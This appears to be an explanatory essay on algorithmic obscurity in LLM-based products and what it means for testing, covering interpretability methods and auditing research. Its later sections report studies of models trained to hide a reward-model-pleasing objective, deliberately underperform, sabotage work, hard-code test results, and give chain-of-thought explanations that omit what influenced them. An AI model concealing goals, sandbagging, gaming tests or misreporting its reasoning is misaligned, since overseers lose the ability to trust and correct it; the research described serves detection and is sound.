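# Algorithmic obscurity in LLM-based systems and what it means for testing and trust

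## What algorithmic obscurity means

Algorithmic obscurity is the hidden relation between input and output in a computer system whose procedure came from training rather than from a programmer. James Bach and Michael Bolton, software testers who teach a method called Rapid Software Testing, use the term for a difficulty with products built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To find out why an ordinary program did something, a tester can read the source code or ask the person who wrote it. The core of an LLM has no such source code. Developers write the program that trains the model, and the training sets a very large collection of numbers that determine the output.

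Opacity is an older and broader term than algorithmic obscurity. A system is opaque to anyone who cannot see how it works, whatever the reason. The owner may keep it secret, for example, or the person may be unable to read code. Algorithmic obscurity is opacity caused by the absence of a human-written procedure, and it affects the system's developers as well as its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on contributions from more than 100 experts, describes general-purpose models' behaviour and the way they gain capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

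### Bach and Bolton's account

Bolton and Bach (2024), in *What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?*, put algorithmic obscurity first in a numbered list of what makes AI different for a tester. They argue that algorithms, rather than intentional, socially aware people, both generated and selected the software. That hides the relationship between input and output, so nobody can fully know what the product can do or what is wrong with it, which lowers what they call epistemic testability. Their slides for a talk in Ljubljana almost a year later, also titled *What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?* (2025), have nearly the same wording.

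Bolton and Bach use "testing" to mean evaluating a product by learning about it through experience, exploration and experiment. A test is an experiment in which the tester operates the product under chosen conditions and observes what happens. An oracle is anything a tester uses to recognise a wrong output, such as a specification, a rival product or the tester's own knowledge of the subject. Coverage is the extent to which the tests have reached the inputs, features and conditions that might matter. It is never complete, because even a simple program accepts more inputs than anyone could try. A regression is a fault that appears in something that worked before a change. Kitsios, in *Bug fixed, now what?*, describes a regression test for a bug as one that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone.

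*Heuristics of Software Testability* (Bach, 2025) lists five kinds of testability: epistemic, value-related, project-related, subjective and intrinsic. Bolton explained them in *Deeper Testing 3 Testability* (2017), published on his site, DevelopSense. Every team has what he calls a risk gap, the difference between what it knows about a product and what it needs to know. A product that people do not know well is harder or slower to test. The later slides define epistemic testability more loosely, as the size of this gap, so reducing it would, read literally, be an improvement. The sensible reading is that epistemic testability falls as the gap grows.

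It can fall while the other kinds of testability stay high. Intrinsic testability, for example, concerns what the product itself offers the tester, such as logs and interfaces that a script can drive. The maker of an LLM-based product can log every request and answer and let testers send ten thousand requests overnight, but the testers may still have little idea how the product will answer the next unfamiliar request.

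Radical fragility is second on the list, and Bolton and Bach derive it from algorithmic obscurity. They argue that people cannot fix an obscure machine learning model at its core, and cannot easily repair it or harden it against surprising regressions, which further lowers epistemic testability. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the faulty line, change it, and look up what else depends on it to know what to retest. In a trained model, the fault has no known line. The developer can train the model more, or on different data, but this changes parameters that also affect behaviour that used to be fine. Nobody can tell from the parameters which behaviour changed, so earlier test results become less reliable. The argument gives a reason to expect side effects, but experiments are needed to show how often a repair stays local.

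Strictly speaking, nobody can fully know the problems of any software product. Nobody has tried every input to a word processor, for example. But a word processor's code has named parts, each written for a purpose, and these help a tester predict how it will handle untried inputs. A tester who learns that all dates pass through one function has a reason to think that a fault with one date will show up with others. Testers have few such reasons with an LLM, though researchers have started to recover some by studying the inside of models, so they have to rely more on watching outputs.

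### How training produces a hidden procedure

A very small model helps to explain the phrase "generated and selected by algorithms". *microgpt*, Karpathy's guide from February 2026, presents a complete GPT-type language model in a single 200-line Python file. The file trains and runs the model, and Karpathy calls everything beyond it "just efficiency". According to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a teaching page about the same code, the code's six components, from the dataset to the step that picks the output, exist in every production LLM.

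The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) describes a program trained on 32,000 names. The program splits each name into tokens, the units of text that a model works on. It uses 27 tokens, one for each letter and one to mark the start of a name, while commercial models mostly use words and fragments of words. The model's weights are 4,192 adjustable numbers, initially set at random. Training takes one name at a time. The program uses the weights to compute a probability for each of the 27 tokens that might come next, compares those probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

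Progress in training is measured by the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. Guessing at random among 27 tokens gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3, which is where microgpt starts. After 1,000 names the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to a probability of roughly 1 in 11. The model has learned something about names, but nobody gave it a rule about vowels or about how names tend to end. If the 4,192 numbers now amount to such a rule, somebody would have to find it.

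To use a trained model, a person or another program supplies a prompt, the text for the model to continue. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random in proportion to them, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. At temperature *T*, a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperatures close to zero, the software draws it almost every time.

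The model is only one part of an LLM-based system, which is the product people use. The system also includes prompts written by the vendor, document search, tools such as a calculator or a web browser, filters, and the software that serves the model to users. Bolton and Bach title one of their slides "An AI Product is Never Just AI" and label the model on it "the mysterious AI part". Most of the rest is ordinary software, and a tester with access to it can examine it as such. The obscurity comes from the model, but it affects the system wherever the system's behaviour depends on the model's output.

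### Older accounts of opacity

Philosophers of science have studied a related problem in computer simulations, and most of them start from Paul Humphreys's work. According to *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), Humphreys argued in 2004 that simulations are opaque because most of their steps cannot be inspected directly. In 2009 he gave a general definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible.

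Beisbart objects that the definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. If we divide a simulation into a few large pieces, each piece is clearly relevant, but a scientist can know them all. If we divide it into single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. The same dilemma arises for LLMs. Anyone can learn in an afternoon that text becomes tokens, tokens become scores, and scores become a choice. Nobody could know every single multiplication, but hardly any of them is interesting by itself.

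Another of Beisbart's arguments applies more directly to testing. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked each one. She may still not understand how a value at one step depends on earlier values, or be able to say what would have happened if one of them had been different. Because Susan can know the steps without understanding them, Beisbart defines opacity more broadly, as the degree to which humans find it difficult to know and to understand why a method's outcomes arise. He draws on the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, which includes the ability to infer what a slightly different starting point would have led to. A tester who has seen a product handle one request correctly and wonders about a similar request lacks this particular ability.

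Beisbart restricts his argument to simulations, but applying it to LLMs gives a gloomier result. He considers three ways to explain the outcome of a climate simulation: through the physics of the hardware, through the computations, or through the modelled climate, meaning its initial state and governing equations. Only the third is realistically within human reach, because people built the simulation to represent oceans and atmosphere using known equations. LLMs offer no comparable explanation, since nobody built them out of grammar, facts and rules of inference. Checking that the computations are correct also establishes less for an LLM. For a simulation, a large part of the job is to verify that the computer solved the intended equations properly. In an LLM, every multiplication can be right and the answer still false, because no equation stated what the answer should have been, so the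 tester needs an external oracle to judge it.

The literature draws on work about machine learning as well as simulations. In 2016, writing about machine learning in areas such as credit and spam filtering, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, when companies and states keep some systems secret. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people could not follow the code if they had it. The third comes from the scale and character of machine learning itself, and it includes algorithmic obscurity. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Burrell's explanation of this third form as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

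*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to eight sources, and two of its additions help define the term more exactly. The first is "foreign representation". A neural network, such as an LLM, spreads information across many numbers in a form that training produced without regard to human readers. Sometimes the content still matches a human concept, such as "tree", and only the encoding is strange. In other cases the network responds to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people. The second is lost knowledge, which the paper illustrates with COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still rely on while its last generation of programmers retires. A bank that can't read its COBOL program has lost an understanding that some employee once had, whereas no employee ever had that understanding of an LLM.

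### When every number is visible

Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Such a model may still not be fully transparent. Creel divides transparency into three kinds and argues that a person can have any one of them without the others.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Creel gives an example of a problem that only run transparency exposes. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, which reading the code would not reveal.

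With a downloaded LLM, run transparency is within reach. The owner can record the prompt, the temperature, the random draws, the hardware and every intermediate number on the way to an answer. (The training run is a different matter, since publishing the weights does not publish the data.)

Language models also have a good deal of structural transparency. The code that runs a model is short, and we can say where each weight enters the calculation. In microgpt, 432 of the 4,192 weights turn each of the 27 tokens into a list of 16 numbers, and 256 do the same for positions in the name. Another 1,024 are used in attention, the step that combines information from earlier letters. A further 2,048 transform the result, and the last 432 convert it into scores. However, Creel warns that identifying the components explains little when they are tiny, simple and very numerous, as the units of a neural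 network are.

Functional transparency is the kind that LLMs partly lack. Creel points out in a footnote that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that results from it. People wrote the learning algorithm and know it well. They also chose the data and the shape of the network, so some human intention went into an LLM. But they don't know the learned algorithm. Creel gives the example of a network that classifies images. With the weights and the image in hand, an observer could in principle trace the response of thousands of neurons and predict the classification, but would still not know why the network got the image right or how much each neuron contributed. Likewise, anyone can state that microgpt multiplies a given value by a given weight at a given step, but there is no written record of which regularity of names that weight helps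 to capture, if any.

The weights and code together state an LLM's algorithm completely and unambiguously, so running the model always shows what it does with a given input. But this is useful only for inputs that somebody actually runs. Functional transparency, in Creel's sense, would let a person say something in advance about a whole class of inputs. For much of what an LLM does, there may be no rule short enough for a human to hold in mind, in which case the obscurity would persist however good the tools became. If such rules do exist, the obscurity reflects the present state of research. The definition of algorithmic obscurity does not settle which of these is true.

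### Randomness, size and secrecy

Obscurity is different from randomness, though people often attribute the unpredictability of LLMs to chance because the same prompt can produce two different answers. *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an animated guide to microgpt, explains that the code fixes the starting point of its random number generator at 42, so every run makes the same "random" choices in the same order and gives identical results, even on different computers. This removes the randomness for practical purposes, but the learned procedure remains just as hidden. Conversely, anybody can completely understand a program that simulates the throw of a die, even though nobody can guess the next number. Removing the randomness lets a tester repeat a fault, which helps a lot when reporting it, but doesn't explain it.

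Size is harder to separate from algorithmic obscurity. Creel attributes the structural opacity of a large climate or cosmology simulation to its size, because a similar but smaller program would be easier to understand. Size also makes LLMs more obscure, but even a tiny one can be hard to understand. The weights of microgpt would fit on a few printed pages, and hardly anyone could tell from them what the model has learned about names.

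The boundary is blurry on both sides. Some networks are small enough to understand; Creel mentions perceptrons, simple ancestors of today's networks, that compute a logical AND or OR. Programs written by people can also become nearly obscure. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work for no principled reason. Creel counts these as a loss of functional transparency too, since after enough of them nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program carries out. Still, a person added each kludge to fix a problem, which gives testers a limited but usable explanation that they don't have for a network's weights.

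Secrecy is in principle the easiest to distinguish from algorithmic obscurity. A lender that hides its credit-scoring formula makes it opaque to applicants, but the lender's own analysts may understand it well. Disclosing the formula would remove this opacity. Mann and colleagues mention the attempt to reverse-engineer the scoring algorithm of SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, as well as legal remedies and whistle-blowing. None of these would make an LLM easier to understand if its weights are already public.

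The LessWrong post *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message* reports a 2026 conference talk by Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. Nelson argued that the AI industry, in its public statements, seems to deliberately blur the difference between what is truly unknowable about the technology and what companies know but withhold. The difference matters to testers because it determines what is worth requesting. A vendor has the hidden instructions in the prompt, the results of internal tests and the date the model last changed. But there may be nobody who can explain why the model gave a particular answer, so it makes sense to question a vendor who offers an explanation.

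### Opaque to whom, and for what

Humphreys treated opacity as relative to a particular person at a particular time, and most later writers keep some version of this. Mann and colleagues note that a system can be transparent to an expert and opaque to a layperson, but they also allow that opacity is partly objective, since a deep neural network is in itself more opaque than a set of hand-coded rules. Algorithmic obscurity is mostly objective in this sense. Expertise helps a great deal in understanding the learning algorithm, the code and the hardware, but much less in understanding the learned procedure, where the engineer who trained the model and the customer who bought access to it are closer to equals.

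How much transparency people need depends at least as much on their purpose as on their expertise. Creel opens with the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers 600 million collision events a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but 100 of them. If the aim is only to save the interesting events quickly, a good record on known cases may be enough. Physicists who want to be sure that nothing new is being discarded need to know why the procedure drops certain events, and some of them have called the change to deep learning "a nightmare". Creel advises working out which kind of transparency a task requires and pursuing that kind, since a partial view can be enough for a particular goal.

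By this measure, an LLM is opaque for some purposes but not others. An engineer can work out how much memory a model needs from the number of weights and the precision of each, without knowing what the model has learned. But testers have to say something about how a product will behave on inputs nobody has tried, and to support such a statement they would need to understand the learned procedure.

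Bach and Bolton's argument concerns what people know about a product. How much they need to know depends on its use, so the better guide to what they need is the risk gap, which is the difference between the two. If a product suggests names for a new kitten, the gap is small, even though nobody can explain the suggestions. If the same model is used in a product that reads doses off prescriptions, the gap is very wide, although the model is just as obscure. Whether anyone could still be justified in trusting the prescription reader depends on what other evidence there is about how it behaves, not on its obscurity alone.

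## How much of a model's working can be read

Recording every number that a downloaded model computes is easier than working out what the numbers stand for. In an LLM, text passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a bank of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum into a single value, its activation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a typical neuron does many apparently unrelated jobs. Researchers therefore can't build a dictionary of the model by simply labelling each neuron with one concept.

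### One neuron, many concepts

The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads the concepts over overlapping groups of neurons.

A toy layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, say cats, taxes and Tuesdays. Each concept has its own pair of activations: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for Tuesdays. To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair and adds the results. A text about cats scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others, so the next layer gets the right answer if it ignores negative scores. But the first neuron takes part in all three concepts, which makes it impossible to label, and taxes and Tuesdays each need both neurons. The scheme also relies on the concepts rarely appearing together. In a text about all three, the three pairs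 add up to (0, 0), and the next layer can't detect any of them.

Real models do this on a much larger scale. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who developed one of the tools described below, note that an interpretable concept is typically a combination of extremely many neurons. A single behaviour draws on many such combinations across several layers.

Very small networks can be an exception. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports the full verification of a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, that had learned only to add whole numbers. Nobody has done anything comparable for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says of the company's Claude models that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

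### From activations to features

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Much of this research now starts by training a second network to re-express the model's activity in more readable units, called features. The second network has far more features than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper to the *Biology* study, uses a version called a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to imitate the output of the model's neurons.

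Training the transcoder minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a penalty that grows as more features become active. The reconstruction error is Σ‖ŷ − y‖², where y is the real output of a layer's neurons, ŷ is the transcoder's copy, and the sum runs over the layers. A heavier penalty gives a shorter and more readable list of active features but a worse copy. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They label the features after training, mostly by looking at the texts that activate each one, and some features match a recognisable idea such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

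The next step is to replace the model's neurons with the transcoder, creating a "replacement model". The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on a test set that left out tokens the original predicted easily. Since that isn't close enough to explain individual answers, the researchers add a correction for each prompt that makes up the difference at every point, and they keep attention fixed as it was in the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but only because of the corrections.

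The researchers use this corrected model to draw an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt, through the active features, to the candidate output tokens. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. Because attention is fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows, so researchers can tell how much each earlier feature contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand.

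The graph is a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model and the original may work differently. To test it, researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

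### How one model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of these methods because everyone knows one way to do it. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered 95. They also plotted how active each relevant feature was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so each plot describes its feature completely within that range.

Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 along several parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. A third, moderately precise path helps narrow down the size. The number closest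 to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the size and last-digit paths both support the features for that answer.

The features for pairs of endings work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for them. A feature is active when its total input, a weighted sum, is above a threshold. Its total input for 1+4 plus that for 2+3 must equal its total input for 1+3 plus that for 2+4, because the same four digits contribute to both. A feature that was active for 1+4 and 2+3, which both make 5, would therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which does. So the network can't get from the digits to their sum in one step, and the table entries provide the step in between.

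Suppressing features in the original model mostly confirmed this account. Suppressing the features for the ending 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and left the tens alone. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the ending 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied with the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning how to add.

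The difference would matter to someone testing the model's arithmetic. A tester who believed the schoolbook account would try sums with a lot of carrying, such as 999+1. The traced account suggests a different risk, that the rough estimate is too far off and the model gets the last digit right but the tens wrong, answering 85 or 105, for example.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where the next time listed had to end in 5. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year of publication by, in effect, adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

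An entry like this gives a tester the same kind of clue as a shared function in ordinary code. But it is one feature in one model, and the researchers leave to future work the question of how the model detects that a text requires addition.

### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published examples are successes. Even in those examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

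Attention is one of the largest gaps in the method, which takes as given where the model moved information from and so can't explain why it came from there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked that option as correct, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, which is the step that most needs explaining.

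The corrections added to the replacement model are another gap, because they represent activity that the features fail to capture and nobody can interpret them. In one test, the researchers asked for a password-stealing program in jumbled upper- and lower-case letters. The model refused, but the graph at the jumbled tokens consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. They suspect that the transcoder copies the model badly on text unlike its usual training text, which is a problem for testers because they look for unusual inputs.

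Graphs also show only active features, although sometimes the important fact is that a feature stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and these are on by default. Features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore invent an answer because the default features were wrongly suppressed, and a graph doesn't show this unless researchers already suspect it and add the inactive features themselves. The features may also be too narrow. The researchers collected twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

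More worryingly, a graph could look convincing and be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a toy model whose true procedure the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a procedure of several steps with one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. On a prompt about capitals, one kind of transcoder gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while theirs merged the chain into a single layer. Their version is easier to read, but it may hide how the model reaches its answer.

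Even a correct graph is of limited use to a tester, because it explains only one output token for one prompt. Researchers can study the connections between features across all prompts, but many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues filtered these out well enough to give a general description of how the model adds small numbers, which is a narrow domain.

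### Searching for an objective planted in a model

Case studies can't show whether someone would find a problem without knowing it was there. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team secretly gives a model a flaw, and other teams try to find it.

The flaw concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model's training included invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and further training rewarded it for catering to some of these biases. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it also began to cater to biases that were described in the documents but never rewarded, such as higher scores for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests a general objective of getting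 high scores from reward models, rather than a list of learned habits. The training also penalised any mention of the biases, so the model would not reveal the objective when asked.

Four teams that did not know the objective then looked for it with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without access failed. With only four teams, it is hard to say how much the interpretability tools helped. The result bears more clearly on outside testers, who rarely get training data from vendors and so are usually in the position of the team that failed.

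The objective was easy to see when Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model, but they already knew the answer. A feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text had no chat formatting. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of adding a verse about the poem from about 48% to about 12%.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and many agents pooling their findings found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. This is the best evidence that internal access helps in this game, although Anthropic also used the game while developing the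 agents, which may have inflated the result.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with less encouraging results. Some models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and auditors had to identify them without knowing in advance which they were. Several interpretability methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming on purpose. They say these results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

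In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train models not to confess it, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours.

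The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internal activity. It used a helper program to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to withhold information. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. One that was meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

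Interpretability tools helped with some models. In one set of runs, on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. A list of the model's active features pointed to regulation and governance, and with that lead the agent found the bias 8 times. It still did better with the best text-only tools, finding the bias 15 times.

In other cases the tool showed the evidence and the agent missed it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results. The tool listed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have used the same clues better. But on the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The planted behaviours may also be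 easier to find than real ones, because the researchers trained each one into a model directly and narrowly.

Some newer tools are meant to make a model's internals easier to use. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activity. They recovered secrets that the other model had learned to deny, though they had been trained only on much simpler tasks. They were also among the best internal tools in *AuditBench*. However, an oracle is itself a language model, so its answers need checking too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model with a reference version to find what changed, using one method that compares weights and another that compares outputs. Testers outside the company will often have no reference version.

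Developers often release a model with a system card, a document describing how they tested it. Anthropic used its agents in the audit of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model. The investigator agent, which has interpretability tools, and a second agent that only holds conversations both found notable behaviours. The published assessment details what the conversational agent found.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's audit that used only transcripts of behaviour. A human auditor with an automated assistant had two hours to judge five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work, and classified all five correctly. The assistant alone would have caught only one saboteur, because averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured the incriminating ones. None of the saboteurs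 had learned to hide, which made the task easier than the one Marks and colleagues set.

### The model's own account

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, special tools and a lot of time. Text is much easier to read, and many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought described the model's real procedure, most of the obscurity would disappear. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it describes what actually influenced the answer.

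The common test of faithfulness uses planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, then repeat the question with a hint towards a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it or hidden data that seems to reveal the answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

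*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known study of this kind, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation does not indicate its completeness. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for exploiting hints. The models exploited them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

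Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned a hint that had swayed them ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggested answer. A rough keyword count found admissions in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone reading only the answers would miss most of them.

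*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a rate of 89.4% for another open model, Qwen3-8B. These numbers are higher than those from 2025, but they come from different models and counting methods. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

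Critics of the hint test argue that it confuses leaving something out with misreporting. People often leave things out when they explain a decision, and what they do say may still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by having models write many chains of thought for the same question and checking whether at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, so its single attempts had often just been incomplete. Other models stayed below 50% on the same hint, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in visual patterns or data.

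Lindsey and colleagues compared some chains of thought with the activity inside the model. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation that matched the graph of that activity. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it described using a calculator it didn't have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. When the prompt included a user's suggested result, the model worked backwards from that result and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. All three explanations read like ordinary working.

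How a model's explanations relate to its success can also vary by domain. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models optimise compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, and explain their choices. The choices worked more often than the explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. On a second task, tuning the settings of a training run, the explanations were right more often than the choices worked, by almost the same margin. The explanations were coherent on both tasks, so a reader could not use coherence to tell which kind of failure to expect.

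A chain of thought can also be faithful and still lead to a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across models and sets of questions. It also found that the final step from reasoning to answer tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer, which might help testers decide which answers to check first.

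The argument for reading chains of thought anyway is that they can be useful even when incomplete. Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that a monitor needs only text that tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety, not a perfect record of the computation. A study by Cornish and Rogers, also cited by Young, gives this some support. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

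An admission like that is strong evidence and takes almost no effort to collect. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence, because models often leave out what influenced them. Testers can reasonably use chains of thought to find problems, but not to rule them out.

### How far reading could go

Researchers disagree about whether a model's internals will ever be readable enough for assurance, meaning a justified claim that the model will not fail in some particular way. Lindsey and colleagues have the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering models, which they hope will let them judge whether models are fit for their purpose. They compare their tools to early microscopes and treat the present limits of their method as a guide to what to work on next. Ameisen and colleagues likewise see ways to extend their graphs to attention, and they expect better methods to replace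 their own.

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* describes inserting a verified addition network into a larger untrained one and training the combination to both add and subtract. The larger network made extensive use of the verified part, which made the rest easier to check. In principle, developers could build a model around parts that people already understand. This is hard to scale because most of what people ask of a chatbot lacks the kind of exact definition that arithmetic can be verified against.

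Other researchers now have more modest goals. Contributors to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, want the field to spend more effort using existing tools to learn practical things about models, and to let that experience guide new methods. Several groups have rebuilt the graph method for small open models, so researchers no longer need access to a company's own systems to do this work.

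The results of *AuditBench* support the modest aim of giving investigators practical help, at least for now, rather than the aim of providing assurance. Assurance requires a negative claim, such as that nothing in the model gives it a hidden loyalty, and no one can make that claim while part of the model's activity remains uninterpreted. Practical help requires much less, because an investigator can get a useful lead from a list of features that mentions regulation, even if the list is incomplete and noisy, and then check it by ordinary testing.

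It is less clear whether future methods will also disappoint. In a discussion of *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible methods for looking inside models. The commenter still counted the results as evidence against searching for new methods, because so much similar work had already produced little.

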